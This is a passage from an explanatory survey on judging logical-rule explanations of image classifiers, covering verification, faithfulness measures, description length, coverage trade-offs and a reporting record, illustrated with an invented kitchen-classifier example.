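But proofs were rare. The first regions were boxes that spanned the range of each of the 512 activations among images classified as trucks, or as cars. Mangal and colleagues then tried smaller boxes around groups of similar images, 11 for trucks and 10 for cars. Violations shrank, but only three boxes satisfied all the specifications, and each of those contained a single point, so proving the specifications there was no different from testing that point. When they applied the method to CLIP itself, the solver found a counterexample to every specification, even in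 boxes that extended only a quarter of a standard deviation from the average.

These failures don't show that the classifier uses the wrong concepts. A box lets each activation take any value in its range independently of the others, so it contains many combinations that no photograph produces. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to such combinations. A proof for the whole box would hold for every image whose activations fall inside it, but a counterexample may not correspond to any image.

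The specifications were also simpler than the kitchen rule. Each one compared two concepts given the network's answer, whereas the kitchen rule predicts the answer from a combination of concepts. The language can express "if the image has an oven and a sink, the network returns *kitchen*", but the reported experiments didn't test rules in that direction. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) makes the same comparisons between concepts but measures them statistically instead of trying to prove them.

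#### Searching for counterexamples

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, object that CLIP can confuse similar concepts, such as a circle and an octagon, and that the method of Mangal and colleagues reads all concepts from one layer. They propose attaching a probe for each concept to whichever layer suits it, then searching for a small change to an image that breaks a rule such as "red AND octagonal implies stop sign". Graded versions of AND and NOT let them score the violation, so standard attack programs can use its gradient in the search.

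A counterexample would refute the rule as the probes define it, but the probes may be wrong. For example, the altered sign could have turned grey while the "red" probe stayed positive. Failing to find a counterexample does not prove the rule, since the search may have missed one. The proposal is a short position paper, and its claims about efficiency are still hypotheses.

#### Minimal sets of concepts

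Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) ask a question closer to the kitchen rule in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. For a given image, they look for the smallest sets of concepts that are sufficient for the network's answer, meaning that the answer stays the same whichever other concepts they erase from the activations. They also look for the smallest sets whose erasure changes the answer.

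With a vocabulary of 300 concepts, checking one pair for sufficiency would take 2²⁹⁸ runs. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to a single run by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the original answer into a different one. They can then erase all the other concepts at once, and if the answer stays the same, it must also stay the same when only some of those concepts are erased. This let them analyse versions of CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 with 150 to 300 concepts.

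The guarantee holds only if that assumption does, and they support the assumption with experiments but don't prove it. The assumption would fail for a rule with a NOT, such as "kitchen if oven AND NOT bed". If an image shows an oven and a bed, the answer is "not kitchen", and erasing both concepts leaves it unchanged. Restoring only the oven then changes the answer to "kitchen". Vasu and colleagues saw signs of such rules in ordinary classifiers, where removing objects sometimes raised the score for a class.

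The results also depend on how the concepts are erased. For images that the ResNet18 correctly classified as cars, one search found an average of 548 minimal sufficient sets per image with one erasure method and 92 with another. Both counts reflect the erasure method as well as the network. When one image has hundreds of sufficient sets, no single set is the rule behind the answer.

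## Choosing and reporting a score

The kitchen rule matches the network on 95.1% of the photographs. Always answering "not kitchen" would match it on 66.5%, while the shorter rule "oven OR fridge" matches it on 95.9%. Whether 95.1% is a good score depends on these comparisons and on what the rule is for, and researchers have no agreed threshold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, argue that the lack of a general way to judge explanations has limited progress in interpretability. They cite two teams whose explanations of how the same model performs an algorithmic task both seemed valid but contradicted each other.

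A good rule agrees with the network (fidelity), covers most inputs, is short, matches the network's intermediate variables and is useful to its reader. Improving one of these qualities often worsens another. For example, the rule "oven" is a single word, but its fidelity is only 89.7%. A rule that makes no prediction for difficult photographs has higher fidelity on the rest but lower coverage. Fidelity also can't distinguish between formulas that have the same truth table but different intermediate variables.

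How useful a rule is depends on who reads it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) defines a function as interpretable to a person if the person, after translating the inputs into familiar terms, reaches the same answers as the function. If they agree on only some inputs, the function is partly interpretable. This definition suggests testing a rule by asking people to apply it to new photographs and counting how often their answers match the network's. The count may be low for a long formula, even if the formula matches the network well when a computer applies it.

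### Why faithfulness measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents a model's behaviour on a particular input. They study feature attributions, which give each part of the input an importance score, and selected rationales, which pick out a set of important parts. Three common measures for these explanations are:

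- **Infidelity:** use the attribution to predict how much the model's score will fall when parts of the input change, then average the squared errors. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency:** keep only the selected parts and measure how far the score falls. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness:** remove the selected parts and measure how far the score falls. Higher is better.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In their example, a model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each of three attributions selects its two highest-scoring features as the rationale:

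| Attribution | Selected features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure ranks a different attribution best. The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is 0. But the model's score is 1 when only features 1 and 2 are present, which gives this attribution the worst sufficiency of the three. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model itself isn't peculiar.

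Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness measure as three choices. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the evaluator compares with the original. The assessment determines which model responses count in favour of the explanation, and the aggregation combines the assessments into one score. They rewrite eight published measures in this form. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for example, each make a single comparison, while a related measure removes more and more features and averages the drops in the model's score.

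They conclude that the disagreement comes mainly from requiring a rationale to be "faithful" without saying in which sense. The word can mean that the answer depends on the selected features, or that those features are enough to produce it. The evaluator therefore has to justify the choice of measure by the explanation's purpose.

Their case study shows how much the purpose of an explanation can determine the choice of reference. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and dividing the difference in risk score among the applicant's characteristics. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice should help applicants see where they fell short.

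Purpose gives less guidance when characteristics interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The bank's method assigns 2 to each of the interacting characteristics, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting characteristic would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named reason. Ranking characteristics by the effect of correcting each one alone would fail for an OR, where either of two problems is enough for a penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing when both are present.

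### The three choices for a logical rule

The framework excludes tests that modify the model, such as by retraining it, and Shanklin and colleagues don't apply the framework to logical rules. The three choices still apply to rules, but a rule leaves less to decide than an attribution because it specifies an output for every combination of concepts.

| Score | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation | Purpose it suits |
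|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | ordinary photographs | the rule and the network give the same answer | average over photographs | predicting answers for ordinary homes |
| Row average | ordinary photographs | the same | average over combinations | identifying the formula |
| Worst row | ordinary photographs | the same | lowest combination | uses in which a rare failure is costly |
| Agreement on changes | original and edited photographs | the answer changes, or stays the same, as predicted | average over edits | predicting the effect of adding or removing an object |
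| Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) | internal swaps between photographs | the answer after the swap is the predicted one | average over swaps | repairing the network internally |

The first three measures differ only in aggregation, yet the kitchen rule scores 0.951, 0.856 and 0.30 on them.

### Description length

One way to combine fit and simplicity is to measure both in bits, where one bit records the answer to a yes/no question. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the standard form, which is to minimise |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the length of the hypothesis and |D:H| is the length of the data given the hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is the rule, and the data are the network's answers for the 1,000 photographs.

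Someone who knows the rule and the objects in each photograph can reconstruct the network's answers from a list of the disagreements. If the rule disagrees with the network on a share q of n photographs, an efficient code for this list takes about

n × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits.

For the kitchen rule, q is 0.049. Each of the 49 disagreements costs 4.35 bits and each of the 951 agreements 0.07, for a total of 282. (Stating the number of disagreements adds about 10 bits for every rule, so it doesn't affect the comparison.)

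The length of the rule itself depends on the language it is written in. Suppose the language has eight symbols, so that each takes three bits: the three concepts, AND, OR, NOT, "always" and "never". Writing each connective before its parts makes brackets unnecessary, so the kitchen rule becomes "OR, AND, oven, sink, fridge", which takes 15 bits.

| Rule | Disagreements | Bits for the disagreements | Bits for the rule | Total |
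|---|---|---|---|---|
| oven OR fridge | 41 | 247 | 9 | 256 |
| the kitchen rule | 49 | 282 | 15 | 297 |
| fridge | 157 | 627 | 3 | 630 |
| never a kitchen | 335 | 920 | 3 | 923 |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a similar sum to define a good explanation as "hard to vary", meaning that no small edit improves the explanation's fit minus its complexity. The kitchen rule fails this test because deleting "AND sink" saves 41 bits.

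#### Dependence on the language

In this language, "at least two of the three" takes 27 bits, 12 more than the kitchen rule. If "at least two of" replaces "always" among the eight symbols, the first rule takes 12 bits, three fewer than the kitchen rule. Which rule counts as simpler therefore depends on the choice of symbols.

Such differences are too small to affect the totals much with 1,000 photographs, but they can decide the result with 50. Suppose "oven OR fridge" disagrees with the network on 2 of 50 photographs and "fridge" disagrees on 8. Encoding these disagreements takes 12.1 bits for "oven OR fridge" and 31.7 for "fridge". In the eight-symbol language, "oven OR fridge" has the lower total, 21.1 bits compared with 34.7. But if the vocabulary contains the 1,105 concepts that Mu and Andreas used, each symbol takes about 10.1 bits, and "fridge" has the lower total, 41.8 bits compared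 with 42.4.

The score also depends on the code used for the disagreements. The calculation above uses one disagreement rate for all photographs. A more flexible code could use a separate rate for each of the eight combinations, but the disagreements would then take 219 bits to encode under every rule in the table, including "never a kitchen". The eight rates already record how often the network returns "kitchen" for each combination, so the rule adds no information.

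A formula should also be shorter than a plain list of outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) treats evaluating part of a network on every possible input as the naive baseline. With three concepts, the truth table's output column takes 8 bits, so the 15-bit kitchen rule doesn't compress it. With ten concepts, the column takes 1,024 bits, while the same formula needs about 20. A short formula is therefore more impressive when the rule could have used many concepts.

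There is also no agreement on what to count when measuring simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation refers to, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it, and regard the right measure as an open question. The kitchen rule and "at least two of the three" are equally simple by the first measure because both refer to three concepts. Numerical values can add complexity too. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* warns that even a small weight can carry a lot of information if its value is very precise, and the same applies to a finely tuned detector threshold.

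Even a careful count may measure the wrong thing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a network's weights into components and looks for a short description of the ones that matter for each input. It acknowledges that this is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, which is what researchers want.

Description length is more useful once the language is fixed. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) uses it to evaluate sparse autoencoders, balancing the length of a description against its accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length instead of the number of active features gave them a principled way to choose the autoencoder's size and prevented it from splitting features unnecessarily.

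In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) set a minimum faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that meets it, rather than combining faithfulness and complexity into one score. They also accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities. In the kitchen data, a minimum fidelity of 0.85 selects "oven", a minimum of 0.95 selects "oven OR fridge", and no rule over the three concepts reaches 0.96. Because the minimum largely determines which rule is selected, the investigator should set it before seeing the scores.

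### Coverage against faithfulness

An investigator can raise a rule's fidelity by making no prediction where it does badly. The table shows what happens to the kitchen rule:

| Combinations with a prediction | Photographs covered | Fidelity on those photographs |
|---|---|---|
| all eight | 100% | 95.1% |
| all except a lone oven | 98% | 96.4% |
| all except a lone oven or a lone fridge | 94% | 96.9% |
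| all except the three lone objects | 88% | 97.4% |
| only none of the objects or all three | 70% | 98.1% |

The last version has the highest fidelity but is nearly useless for identifying the formula, because "oven", "fridge", "oven OR fridge" and "at least two of the three" all make the same predictions for those two combinations. The two combinations cover 70% of the photographs but are only two of the eight combinations, so the investigator should report both figures.

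The same trade-off arises inside the network, where a hypothesis may fit some inputs and not others. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) therefore assign different inputs to different hypotheses. Inputs that fit none go to a trivial hypothesis, which has no intermediate steps and treats the whole answer as a single value. Because the trivial hypothesis is perfectly faithful but explains nothing, they define strength as the share of inputs assigned to the other hypotheses. They measure faithfulness by IIA.

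In one experiment, Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2-small to evaluate 64 logical expressions such as "NOT (NOT X AND Y)". The model might evaluate the brackets first and then apply the outer NOT, or it might convert the expression to the equivalent "X OR NOT Y". They split these procedures into hypotheses with one intermediate variable each, then assigned as many inputs as possible to each hypothesis while keeping its IIA above a threshold.

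In layer 10, with a threshold of 100%, no single hypothesis covered more than half of the inputs, but one combination of two hypotheses covered 75% and another covered 88%. With a threshold of 80%, every hypothesis and combination covered all the inputs.

Most of these figures are less impressive when compared with the score of a site that has no effect on the output. If the intermediate variable is X, swapping X between two inputs that have the same X should change nothing, so an ineffective site would be perfectly faithful on the half of the inputs where X is true. A second hypothesis with an ineffective site could cover half of the remaining inputs in the same way, for a total of 75%. Of the figures reported at the 100% threshold, only the 88% exceeds what ineffective sites could achieve. The 80% threshold is only slightly above the IIA of an ineffective site, which would be 75% because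 X differs in half of all pairs and affects the answer in half of those.

Assigning inputs to groups after seeing the results also adds hidden complexity. Recording which of three groups each of the 64 inputs belongs to can take up to 101 bits, while listing all 64 answers takes at most 64. A combined hypothesis is a useful summary only if a short description, such as "expressions with an outer NOT", identifies each group and works for new inputs.

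### One number or a profile

A single headline score lets researchers rank new methods against existing ones on the same task. It also gives a search program one quantity to maximise, which such a program needs. If the investigator names the score before the test, they can't pick the most flattering measure afterwards.

A single score can hide a failure, as fidelity does for lone ovens. Averaging several measures doesn't solve this, because the ranking then depends on the weights someone chooses. If fidelity and the row average count equally, "oven" scores higher than "fridge", 0.80 to 0.79. If the row average counts three times as much as fidelity, "fridge" scores higher, 0.77 to 0.76.

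Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer to keep competing qualities separate and look for explanations on the Pareto frontier. An explanation is on the frontier if no other is better on one measure without being worse on another. They also assess four families of interpretability methods on many qualities, such as accuracy, simplicity and how well one explanation covers several phenomena, but don't add up a total. None of the methods does well on every quality.

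However, a profile can leave the choice of rule unsettled, because with enough measures almost every rule is best at something. On fidelity and length alone, the kitchen rule is off the frontier because "oven OR fridge" beats it on both. If we add precision, the kitchen rule returns to the frontier, since it scores 0.947 and "oven OR fridge" scores 0.932.

Putting the criteria in order avoids some of these problems. *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, by Müller, Toborek and colleagues, borrows from a philosophy of science in which a theory must first fit the observations, and a scientist may then reasonably choose the more useful of two theories that do. In the paper's version, a rule system must match every observation used to build it and predict new ones well enough for the user. No rule over the oven, sink and fridge could meet the first requirement, because the highest fidelity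 such a rule can reach is 95.9%.

The most defensible compromise is to choose one main score for the stated purpose, set minimum levels for the others, and publish them all. For example, to identify the formula behind "kitchen", the main score could be the row average, with a minimum of 50% agreement in every row. The kitchen rule would then fail because it misses the minimum in the row for lone ovens, however well it did in other rows. Researchers could compare methods by the main score, and readers with another purpose could use the other scores.

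### A reporting record

Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the choices behind a faithfulness score and the reasons for them, so that others can challenge both. For a logical rule, a short record can be enough. The example below uses the invented kitchen data and adds an invented internal test.

| Item | Entry for the kitchen rule |
|---|---|
| Target | whether "kitchen" is the classifier's most probable class |
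| Rule and purpose | kitchen if and only if (oven AND sink) OR fridge; to identify the formula that the classifier follows |
| Detectors and their errors | people checked every photograph for the three objects; no errors |
| Agreement | fidelity 95.1% on 1,000 fresh photographs (95% interval 93.6% to 96.3%); row average 85.6%; coverage 100%, with all eight combinations present |
| Rivals | "oven OR fridge" 95.9%; "at least two of the three" 92.3%; "oven" 89.7% |
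| Baseline and ceiling | "never a kitchen" 66.5%; best possible formula over these concepts 95.9% |
| Worst combination | oven alone: 30% agreement on 20 photographs |
| Changed-input result | 200 new images with an oven alone: 29% agreement (interval 23% to 36%), made up of 5% in edited kitchens and 53% in other rooms; other combinations not tested |
| Internal test | linear alignment map for "oven AND sink", tested on 400 new pairs: 58% correct where the answer should change, 93% where it should not |
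| Controls | the same search with "window" in place of "oven AND sink": 55% and 92%; untrained network not tested |
| Scope | photographs of homes from one collection; the rule fails for an oven alone, and the internal test gives no good evidence that the network computes "oven AND sink" |

The 58% in the internal test is not encouraging, because the control, "window", does almost as well. To predict the classifier's answers in ordinary homes, the investigator should replace the kitchen rule with "oven OR fridge" and report that this rule is also wrong for 58 of the 200 new images with an oven alone.
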